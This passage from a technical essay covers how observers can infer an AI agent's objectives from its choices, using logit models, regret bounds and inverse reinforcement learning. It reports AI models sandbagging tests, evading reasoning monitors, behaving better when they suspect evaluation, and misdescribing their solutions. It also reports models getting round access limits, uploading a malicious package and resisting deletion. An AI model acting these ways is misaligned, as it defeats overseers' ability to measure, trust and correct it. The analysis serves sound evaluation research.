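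The theorem assumes that a payment adds a known amount to the agent's utility. People usually value money, but a language model may respond to credits as weakly as the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment responded to sponsorship. A delay or a limit on computing time might affect it more, but the observer would have to test this first.

### Learning in use and fixed weights

Low regret is a reasonable assumption for an agent that runs a suitable learning algorithm while the observer watches. Hartline bounds the regret of one standard algorithm, exponential weights, which chooses actions more often the better they have performed. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and *k* actions, its expected average regret after *n* rounds is at most 2√(ln *k* / *n*), whatever happens in those rounds. With five actions, this bound is 0.08 after 1,000 rounds and 0.008 after 100,000. An observer who knew that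 an agent used this algorithm and that the agent saw the payoff of every action could use this bound for *ε*.

Developers usually fix a language model's weights before they release it. Its choices may reflect what worked in training, and no theorem guarantees that its regret will fall in new conditions. Suppose a model learned to accept a task worth 2 that always cost 1. If the cost rises to 3 and the model still accepts every time, its regret is 1 per round. An observer who assumes zero regret would conclude that the task is worth at least 3. A learning agent would eventually stop accepting, so assuming zero regret is safer if the agent changes its behaviour when its choices start to produce poor results.

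A model with fixed weights can still learn within a conversation by adapting to the results it reads. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that a small attention network trained to minimise regret can end up carrying out a known learning procedure once its weights are fixed. In an early study of full-scale models, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), the models' average regret fell over time for many sequences of payoffs, including some that changed arbitrarily.

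This learning normally ends when the conversation does, unless the agent has a memory. Without one, the agent starts over in each episode, so its regret need not be lower in the thousandth episode than in the first. The observer should therefore check whether regret falls within each episode before pooling the episodes.

A fixed model can also cope with new conditions better than an agent that learned in one environment. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compared a language model with a simple bandit algorithm. The algorithm's performance fell sharply outside the environment where it had learned, while the language model kept trading successfully.

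### How much regret language-model agents have

Recent measurements suggest that regret in language-model agents is often high and depends on the setting. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) instructed 11 models to act as merchants and maximise profit. In each of about 79 rounds, a model chose a product design and a price for each of 24 customers, whose tastes it did not know. Three automated rivals competed for the same customers.

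The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned less than a third of the profit that was possible in hindsight. This standard is much harder to meet than the profit from the best fixed action, because it assumes knowledge of each customer's tastes and the rivals' offers. A simple bandit algorithm faced the same difficulty but still earned more than nine of the 21 model configurations did. GPT-5.4 earned about seven times as much at high reasoning effort as with none.

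Some of the lost profit came from winning customers at prices that were too low. An observer who assumed low regret might conclude that such a model valued sales for their own sake, even though its instructions mentioned only profit.

Midway through the game, half the customers changed their tastes without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved the fastest until then, raising the share of customers they won by 46 and 40 percentage points. After the change, they were among the worst at adapting, losing 19 points on average without recovering. An agent's low regret in a stable period is therefore poor evidence that its regret will stay low after a change.

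In *CrashGym* (2026), models made decisions in simulated market crashes, either from observation alone or after running their own experiments. Experimenting lowered average regret from 6.1 to 0.8 for a model called Sol and from 7.7 to 4.6 for one called Luna, though Luna's improvement could be due to chance. Each average covers only 48 decisions.

A model may also fail to act on correct reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), 87% of the explanations that Gemma 2 27B wrote while solving bandit problems were correct. In 58% of those cases, it still picked the best of the options it had already tried instead of the one its reasoning supported. Further training with reinforcement learning lowered regret in two smaller versions of the model.

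For a model with fixed weights, an observer would therefore have to measure *ε* instead of deriving it from a theorem. The observer could assign the model a known objective, record its regret under the conditions of interest, and use that regret as *ε* when estimating the model's own objective. But a level measured under one objective may be far too low for another, since players' regret in Nisan and Noti's auctions depended on the values they had been given.

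## Agents that change their own options or choose with the observer in mind

An agent's regret measures how badly it chooses, but the estimate of its objectives can be wrong even if it chooses perfectly. The logit formula works only if an agent's menu of options is independent of its hidden tastes. This is roughly true of a student in a large school district, who can barely move a school's cutoff and has little reason to fail an exam on purpose. The assumption is much riskier for AI agents, which are often copies of one another and may know that someone is studying them.

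### Copies that want the same thing

Suppose ten copies of one model compete for two tasks. Task a has five places, and task b has room for all ten. Five copies have high priority and five have low priority. The copies' preferences depend on a detail of the context that the observer does not record. In half the contexts all ten copies prefer a, and in the other half all ten prefer b.

| Context | Copies | Feasible tasks | Outcome |
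|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer a | Five with high priority | a and b | a |
| All prefer a | Five with low priority | b | b |
| All prefer b | Five with high priority | a and b | b |
| All prefer b | Five with low priority | a and b | b |

Every copy gets its favourite feasible task, so both outcomes are stable. If the observer pools one context of each kind, there are 15 cases in which both tasks were open, and a copy took task a in five of them. The estimated probability of choosing task a is therefore one third, but the true probability is one half. The error comes from the low-priority copies, which find task a open only when no copy wants it, so in the data they always turn it down.

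Collecting more data does not help. A thousand contexts of each kind would give 5,000 choices of a in 15,000 cases, which is still a third. A single pair of contexts with 10,000 copies and 5,000 places would give the same share. The large-market argument of Fack and colleagues fails here because the copies all move the cutoff together.

The size of the error depends on how scarce a is. Let *p* be the share of contexts in which the copies prefer a, and *k* the number of places at a divided by the number of copies. The estimated odds of choosing a over b are then

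*k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The true odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the estimated utility difference is wrong by ln *k*. This error is −0.69 with five places for ten copies and −2.30 with one place. With one place, the model appears to choose option *a* 9% of the time.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of a model give the same answer. They gave 12 open questions, such as naming any city or colour, to 16 models and 301 people. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others would earn a reward for either matching another participant of the same kind or differing from one. The table shows how often two independent answers matched.

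| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Two copies with the same utility function will often make the same choice even if the random parts of their choices are independent, and the systematic part of the logit model accounts for that agreement. Agreement is a problem for the estimator when the shared preference changes with something the observer has not recorded. These percentages also come from naming cities, which is very different from choosing tasks, so they do not show how strongly copies' tastes would vary together in a real market.

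The last column also matters because models partly avoid an answer when they expect a copy to give it. If each agent can make only one request, its choice may therefore reflect a guess about what the other agents will choose as well as its own preferences.

Most research on such similarity, known as algorithmic monoculture, concerns algorithms that rank applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms are sometimes better off using different, less accurate algorithms than sharing one accurate algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to markets with many participants. In their model, a shared algorithm tends to select applicants employers like less, but it gives more applicants their first choice.

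A single ranking of the agents protects the estimator only if their tastes are independent. The ten-copy market has a single ranking, but its copies share their tastes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that monoculture causes only a limited loss of welfare. That does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because the ten-copy market loses no welfare and still produces the wrong one.

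When copies of a model share preferences, their combined choices can also change the options each one has later. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to what language-model agents choose. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, and the market's institutions determined whether they stayed that way.

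An experimenter can avoid the problem by randomising the menus. In each episode, the experimenter gives top priority to one randomly chosen copy, tells it so, and uses only that copy's choice. Both tasks are then open to that copy whatever the others want, and over many contexts it chooses task a 50% of the time. This discards nine tenths of the choices, but the discarded choices contained little extra information because copies in the same context want the same thing.

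An observer who cannot intervene but knows which episodes share a context can instead calculate the share choosing a within each context and then average over contexts. In the example, the shares are 100% and 0%, which average to the correct 50%. For this to work, every context must have at least one copy with both tasks open.

Using different models as competitors would help less. Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models still gave the same answer 36% of the time when they had no incentive to match.

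### Menus the observer gets wrong

A lottery can determine which options an agent is offered, but not which ones it notices. Economists have the same difficulty when they study how families choose schools. Che and colleagues describe New York's system before 2004, in which students applied to five of more than 600 high-school programmes. Few students can have considered every programme. Fack and colleagues cite a British study that counted only schools near a student's home as options, and one from Ghana that counted only schools of similar selectivity.

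Economists call the options that someone actually weighs a consideration set. In 1977 Charles Manski described choice as a process with two stages, in which a person first forms such a set and then chooses from it. The probability of choosing option *s* is

*P*(*s*) = Σ *P*(considers *C*) × *P*(chooses *s* from *C*)

where the sum runs over every set *C* that contains *s*.

Suppose an AI agent always notices task b but notices task a in only 60% of episodes, perhaps because task a appears deep in a long document. When it notices both, it chooses task a 75% of the time, so it chooses task a in 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of all episodes. An observer who assumes that the agent always notices both tasks will estimate the utility of task a as 0.20 lower than that of task b, when it is actually 1.10 higher.

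Either inattention or dislike could explain the 45% share. The experimenter can tell them apart by making task a much more attractive, for example by removing a delay the agent is known to avoid. If this adds 3 to the utility of task a, an agent that always considers both tasks will choose it 94% of the time. The inattentive agent will choose it only 59% of the time, because it notices task a in only 60% of episodes and cannot choose it in the rest.

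A ceiling like this could also mean that the agent refuses option a outright in some contexts. The added reward might also draw attention to option a, which would raise the ceiling. Making the agent summarise every option before it chooses can test for inattention. If it then chooses option a more often, inattention probably contributed to the ceiling.

Agents may also avoid tasks they cannot do. Suppose a model values only finished work, and knows that it can finish a 30% of the time and b 90% of the time. If it chooses b, the observer learns that

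0.3 × *v*(a) ≤ 0.9 × *v*(b)

where *v* is the value of a finished task. The model could value a finished a up to three times as much as a finished b and still choose b. The observer therefore needs a separate test of ability, and has to assume that the model's beliefs about its ability are roughly right.

A menu can also be too short, because it may leave out options that the rules forbid but the agent can still reach. Admission cutoffs reveal a student's options because a rejected student cannot simply take a seat. A restriction on an AI agent reveals the agent's options only if the agent cannot get round it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models got round restrictions. Some reached data that should have required an access token or a fee, and others used URL-shortening services to get past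 limits in their tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not publish how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs. Anthropic's report therefore shows that a list of an agent's feasible options can be wrong, but not how often.

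In a more extreme setting, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). The rate may be very different for ordinary tasks.

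UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes another cyber evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an external service. An observer who considered only the intended options would have expected the model to fail whatever its objective was.

Discarding episodes in which the model changed its own options can bias the estimate. Suppose a model wants data behind a paywall but can use a free, inferior source or stop work. In 100 episodes, it uses the free source 50 times, stops 30 times and gets round the paywall 20 times. Without the last 20 episodes, the free source seems to be worth ln(50/30), or 0.51, more than stopping. But the model may get round the paywall mainly when it cares most about finishing. If it would otherwise have used the free source in all 20, the difference would be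 ln(70/30), or 0.85.

The observer should therefore list the agents' options only after reading the records of what they did, and should count any workaround as a separate option. A closed environment makes the options easier to establish. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. However, a closed environment also removes some of the options an observer may most want to know about.

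### Underperforming on purpose

Tests of ability help only if the agent tries to pass them. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation "sandbagging". If an agent's score also determines its priority, sandbagging breaks the assumption that priorities are independent of hidden tastes.

Suppose a model prefers task b to task a in 60 of 100 episodes and a to b in the other 40. It can do task a only if it passes a test. In 30 of the 60 episodes in which it prefers b, it fails the test on purpose, which makes a unavailable. The observer sees 70 episodes with both tasks available, and the model chooses a in 40 of them, or 57%, although it prefers a in only 40% of all episodes. Task a looks more attractive than it is, the opposite of the error in the market with ten copies, because the model has removed many of the episodes in which it would have turned a down.

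If a lottery decides priority instead, failing the test no longer removes any options. The observer may still need the test to distinguish inability from dislike, so it matters how often models sandbag and whether anyone can detect it.

Several measurements show that models can sandbag, but in most of them the models were given instructions or goals that encouraged it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers recorded models' scores on a general knowledge test, then told the models what accuracy to aim for. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging. This result partly reflects skill, since a model has to know many of the answers to hit a chosen score.

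OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being detected by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. The evidence therefore doesn't show how often Astra would sandbag unprompted.

The motive is clearer in an older result. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The goals in the prompt strongly influenced deceptive behaviour, so even these results may be better evidence of an assigned objective than of the model's own.

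The usual way to look for sandbagging is to change the consequences of a good score. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model data-analysis questions with and without a note that it has answered ten questions correctly and will lose some of its capabilities if it answers any more. If the questions are equally hard, a lower score with the note is evidence of sandbagging. The system prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so again the experiment does not measure how often models do so without instructions. *Propensities Please* also notes that sandbagging is defined relative to a model's true ability, which may be unknown.

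Very low scores can be informative without a second condition. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25% on a test with four choices per question. The chance of getting 10 or fewer out of 100 by guessing is about 1 in 7,300, so such a score suggests that the person knew many answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists use this reasoning to identify patients who exaggerate an impairment.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried the idea on small language models. When told to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. Favouring one position produces a score near 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, so the test would miss the underperformance. A score at chance level is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* also cites a 2024 study that recovered hidden abilities by adding random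 noise to models. Only researchers who can alter a model's internals can use that method.

Good scores are easier to interpret, as long as the model did not cheat or already know the answers. The observer can test the model under many conditions and treat its best reliable score as a lower limit on its ability. Suppose the best result shows that the model can finish a in at least 30% of attempts. Its success rate on b is at most 100%, so if it knows its own abilities and still chooses b, then *v*(a) is at most *v*(b)/0.3, or about 3.3 times *v*(b). This limit is loose, but it holds even if the model was sandbagging.

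### Choices made for the observer

Even with randomised menus and honest ability tests, an agent can still hide its objective by accepting outcomes it likes less.

A simple model shows how much a choice still reveals. Suppose an agent would benefit if the observer believed that it preferred b to a, and let *M* be the value of that belief to the agent. It will choose b if

*u*(b) + *M* ≥ *u*(a)

Choosing b therefore shows only that

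*u*(a) − *u*(b) ≤ *M*

If *M* is zero, an agent that chooses b likes b at least as much as a. If *M* is 2 in logit units, an agent that chooses b might still like a enough to choose it 88% of the time if nobody were watching. A choice of a is more informative. Apart from random variation, it shows that the agent prefers a by at least *M*, since the agent gave up the observer's good opinion to get it.

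Raising the stakes makes a choice of b more informative. Suppose one decision settles *n* tasks instead of one, and each task adds the same amount of utility. Choosing b now shows that *n* × (*u*(a) − *u*(b)) ≤ *M*, or

*u*(a) − *u*(b) ≤ *M*/*n*

A single decision can rule out a preference for option *a* stronger than *δ* per task only if it settles at least *M*/*δ* tasks, which is 20 tasks if *M* is 2 and *δ* is 0.1. A series of small choices can also do this if *M* is the value of the agent's reputation over the whole series. An agent that chooses option *b* in 20 separate episodes to protect a reputation worth 2 gives up at most 0.1 per episode on average.

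The observer cannot see *M*, but could estimate it by varying the stakes. In the logit model, the log-odds of choosing a are

*n* × (*u*(a) − *u*(b)) − *M*

Suppose a is worth 1.10 more than b per task and *M* is 2. The agent would then behave as follows:

| Tasks settled by one decision | Share choosing a | Log-odds of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | −0.90 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.30 |
| 5 | 97% | 3.50 |

With one task per decision, the agent seems to prefer b. But the log-odds rise by 1.10 with each extra task, and this slope is its true preference for a. Extending the line back to zero tasks gives −2, which identifies *M*.

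This works only if *M* stays the same as the stakes rise. An agent might expect a high-stakes choice to affect the observer's opinion more. If *M* grows by *m* with each extra task, the line rises by only 1.10 − *m* per task. The line is still straight, so the observer could not detect the problem from its shape. When *M* is proportional to the stakes, raising them cannot lower the limit on the agent's preference below *m*.

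The agent also has to believe the stakes are real. In a test, the tasks may be simulated, while the observer's conclusions have real consequences for the agent. If the agent thinks the stakes are real with probability *q*, choosing b shows only that *u*(a) − *u*(b) ≤ *M*/(*qn*). If *q* is 0.1, 20 tasks limit the preference for a over b to at most 1, instead of 0.1. Large stakes are therefore much less useful when the model is good at recognising tests.

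### How models behave when they expect a test

Recent models often recognise tests, and this affects what they do. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

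In logit units, the sentence reduced the appeal of the shortcut by 1.9 for Fable 5.2 and 0.2 for Fable 5.1. If it changed only the model's belief about how closely it was being watched, the 1.9 would estimate the change in *M*. But the sentence might also have implied that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case the model was following an instruction more carefully. The result is also tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and tested one environment with the wording most likely to have an effect.

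Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-lowest model. On closer inspection, though, Fable 5.2 had sometimes misdescribed its solutions. It also exploited weaknesses in a programming task that was not designed as a trap. Its good results on obvious traps are therefore weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

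Anthropic has examined its models' internal states for awareness of being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) discusses the Mythos 5.2 results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, mainly criticising Anthropic for saying very little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

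Without that information, an observer can do little to correct an estimate. Suppose a model chooses a over b in 70% of test episodes, and awareness of the test influences 43% of its choices. If any of those choices could have gone the other way without that awareness, the model might have chosen a in anywhere from 27% to 100% of episodes.

Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested provide some evidence that models behave better in tests than they would if they did not suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages about being evaluated and less common when they inserted such passages. Igor Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that suppressing a model's internal representation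 of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

Conversely, models can mistake a real situation for a test. In an investigation of several security incidents, published in September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Although the harm was real, this choice reveals little about how the model values real harm if it believed the setting was simulated.

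Making tests more realistic should reduce both errors. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Tasks from ordinary work are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented dilemmas, but the comparison does not show whether Astra knew it was being tested.

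An experimenter could also vary the stakes with and without a statement that the episode is a test. If the statement mainly makes the agent care more about the observer's opinion, it should lower the log-odds of choosing *a* by the same amount at every level of stakes. If it makes the agent doubt that the stakes are real, the log-odds should rise more slowly as the stakes increase, which makes the preference look weaker but does not reverse it. If *M* does not change with the stakes, log-odds that rise with the stakes are evidence that the agent prefers *a*, even if it nearly always chooses *b* when the stakes are low.

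## What choices leave undetermined about an objective

Even when an observer has correctly identified the available options and the outcomes are stable, many different objectives can explain the same choices. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward function, which assigns a number to the result of each action. An algorithm then searches for the policy (a rule for acting in every situation) that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour, treated as a policy, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

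### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the main difficulty, which is that any policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of these gives zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same amount. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. This gives a definite answer, but the behaviour fits the rejected reward functions just as well.

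The stability-based estimator avoids the all-zero answer because an all-zero objective would make the logit model predict equal shares for every option. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind. They found that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect maximiser's choices show which option is best but not by how much. Under the logit model, how often the agent picks the worse option also indicates the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues note that this inference depends heavily on the errors having the assumed form.

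Some ambiguity remains even then. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation and is zero once the episode has ended. An observer can replace the reward *R* for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ with

*R*(*s*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. For example, take an agent that earns 10 for finishing a report and needs access to a server to do so. If Φ is 6 while it has access and there is no discounting, the new reward function gives it 6 for getting access and 4 for finishing. If it gives up after getting access, it loses the 6 again. Every complete course of action earns the same total as before, so the agent makes the same choices. This ambiguity is harmless to an observer who only wants to predict behaviour.

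### Separating the objective from the way an agent pursues it

So far, the agent has been good at maximising its reward, apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. If a model always chooses a over b, at least three explanations fit:

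| | Reward for a | Reward for b | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Always choose a |

Three explanations of an agent's behavior remain possible no matter how many situations an observer watches. The agent may be maximizing a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else, minimizing that reward with its signs reversed, or acting out of habit. Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward.

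Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the minimiser or the habit. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and planner. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the minimiser is about as simple as the maximiser. The habit is also simple, because its program only has to reproduce the policy, which every explanation must do. A realistic account of a person's biases would probably be longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that such an account would be longer, but they do not prove it.

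The logit model has the same ambiguity. Suppose we multiply the utilities in its formula by a number *β* that describes how the agent responds to utility. If the agent chooses a over b 75% of the time, we can infer only that *β* times the difference in their utilities is 1.10. Then a could be worth 1.10 more than b, with *β* = 1, or b could be worth 1.10 more than a, with *β* = −1, in which case the agent tends to choose the option it values less. When we use the estimator, we assume that *β* is positive, just as we assume a unit for utility. We make the same assumption about direction when we use stability, because we treat whatever the agent got as its favourite feasible option.

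This is reasonable for students, who rarely try to get into schools they dislike. But an AI system could make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a model's objective is to finish quickly, but it compares the numbers in task descriptions without reading the units. It will choose a 2-hour task over a 90-minute one. If most menus mix units like this, an observer who assumes stability will conclude that the model prefers slow tasks. When developers fix the reading error, the model will start choosing fast tasks and the observer's predictions will fail.

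Writing every duration in minutes would probably expose the error. But the model could still have an objective that favours slow tasks when the units differ and fast tasks when they match. To reject that explanation, the observer has to assume that the model's objective doesn't depend on the units. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible reward or a reasonable way to pursue it.

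Examining a model's internal activity can help distinguish mistaken beliefs from unusual objectives. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, whereas it would have changed if the model were just in the habit of moving in certain directions. They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a different goal. However, some of these moves would be right on the reconstructed grid by chance,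 since there were only four possible moves, and the reconstruction identified only about 70% of the squares correctly.

### Means and ends

An agent may choose an option only because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that doesn't know which is true can't tell whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want, but people face the same problem when they infer an AI system's objective.

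A common method of learning rewards can provably fail completely to separate means from ends. The method compares short pieces of behaviour and assumes that people judge each piece only by the rewards it contains. If people also consider what will happen afterwards, and each comparison covers a single step, the method recovers the value of each situation, which includes all the reward the person expects to follow, instead of its reward.

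The difference can greatly reduce the reward a system earns. In the main example, an agent waits in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal and returns to the neutral state. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose an observer mistakenly gives the unpleasant state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. A system that maximises this estimated reward will stay in the unpleasant state forever, because the estimate is 1 per step there and only 0.21 per step for completing the cycle. The system will then earn a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

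Changing what the options include can help separate means from ends. Suppose a model has to write a report using data from a certain database. It can have either access to the database or a faster processor, and it chooses access 75% of the time. The experimenter then offers the same two options but supplies the data with both. If the model still chooses access 75% of the time, it was not choosing access for the sake of the report. If it chooses access only 40% of the time, the utility of access minus that of the processor has fallen from 1.10 to −0.41, so about 1.5 units of the utility of access came from its usefulness for the report.

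This calculation assumes that supplying the data does not change the value of the processor. If the data makes the processor more useful, the calculation overstates how much of the value of access came from the report. Access might also serve another purpose, such as a later task, so even if the model still chooses access after one change to its options, that does not prove that access is an end in itself.

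Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test with a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. The key was therefore mostly, but not entirely, a means to the goal. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result does not show whether the key had some value to the model or the model collected it only out of habit.

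*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested whether models' aversions were only a means to future reward by examining the last round of a game. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's aversion to deletion served only to protect later rewards, it should have weakened in that round, but it became slightly stronger. *Beyond Mimicry* suggests that safety training may explain why models react to some threats regardless of the incentives. Such a reaction could as easily be a trained habit as a goal the model holds for its own sake.

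### Options the agent has never had

The utility that an observer estimates for an option is an average over the results the option usually has. Suppose a task has succeeded half the time, and its estimated utility is 1. At least three reward functions are consistent with this estimate, but they make different predictions if the chance of success rises to 90%:

| Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average at 50% success | Average at 90% success |
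|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The observer cannot tell from the original choices whether the agent favours success, favours failure or is indifferent. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a new environment changes the probabilities of what follows an action, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result. An experimenter could narrow the possibilities by varying the chance of success and observing the agent's choices.

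Even an observer who knows the objective exactly may be unable to predict choices in new conditions, because they also depend on the agent's beliefs about cause and effect. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. It aims to maximise the success rate and has learned the correct rates for its current patients. It will now treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen:

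| | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 60% | 40% |
| New patients, first set of beliefs | 80% | 20% |
| New patients, second set of beliefs | 40% | 80% |

The AI will choose A under one set of beliefs and B under the other.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a choice. In the example, 40% of current patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half. The observer can't tell from the data what the AI expects to happen when the drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%. The AI may expect A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of new patients, and B for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

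If 90% of current patients already had that blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for A and 45% to 55% for B. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. Predictions are therefore safest when the new conditions were already common in the old data. If an AI system has almost always worked under supervision, its past choices provide little evidence about what it would do unsupervised.

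Preferences may also fail to carry over to a different kind of decision, as in Zhou and Ackerman's sponsorship experiment.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Despite these problems, researchers have recovered useful reward functions from language models. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training with a reward model. They wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

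Their method assumes that training made each response more or less likely according to its reward. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, this gives

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln(*P*<sub>after</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *P*<sub>before</sub>(*y* | *x*)) + constant

where *β* is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The constant can be different for every prompt, so the method compares responses to the same prompt but not across prompts. Beigi and colleagues showed a neural network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to pick out the trained model's response. The network's probability of choosing each response has the same form as the conditional logit, with the five responses as the menu.

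The researchers checked the results by training versions of Llama 2 7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the models trained on the true rewards 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference. Both sets of models had the same starting point and training settings, so this check does not show how well the recovered rewards would work under other conditions.

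Beigi and colleagues also broke the recovered rewards down into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. In a test of models that wrote needlessly long answers, these features included padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. Across three kinds of reward hacking, a randomly chosen hacked response scored higher on the suspicious features than a randomly chosen normal response 86% to 91% of the time. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less suited to finding unexpected kinds. It also recovers only what training changed, so it would miss an objective that the original model already had and training left alone.

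Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, started with a theory of polite speech. They described situations in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five. Models chose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues explained these choices with a utility function that has three parts:

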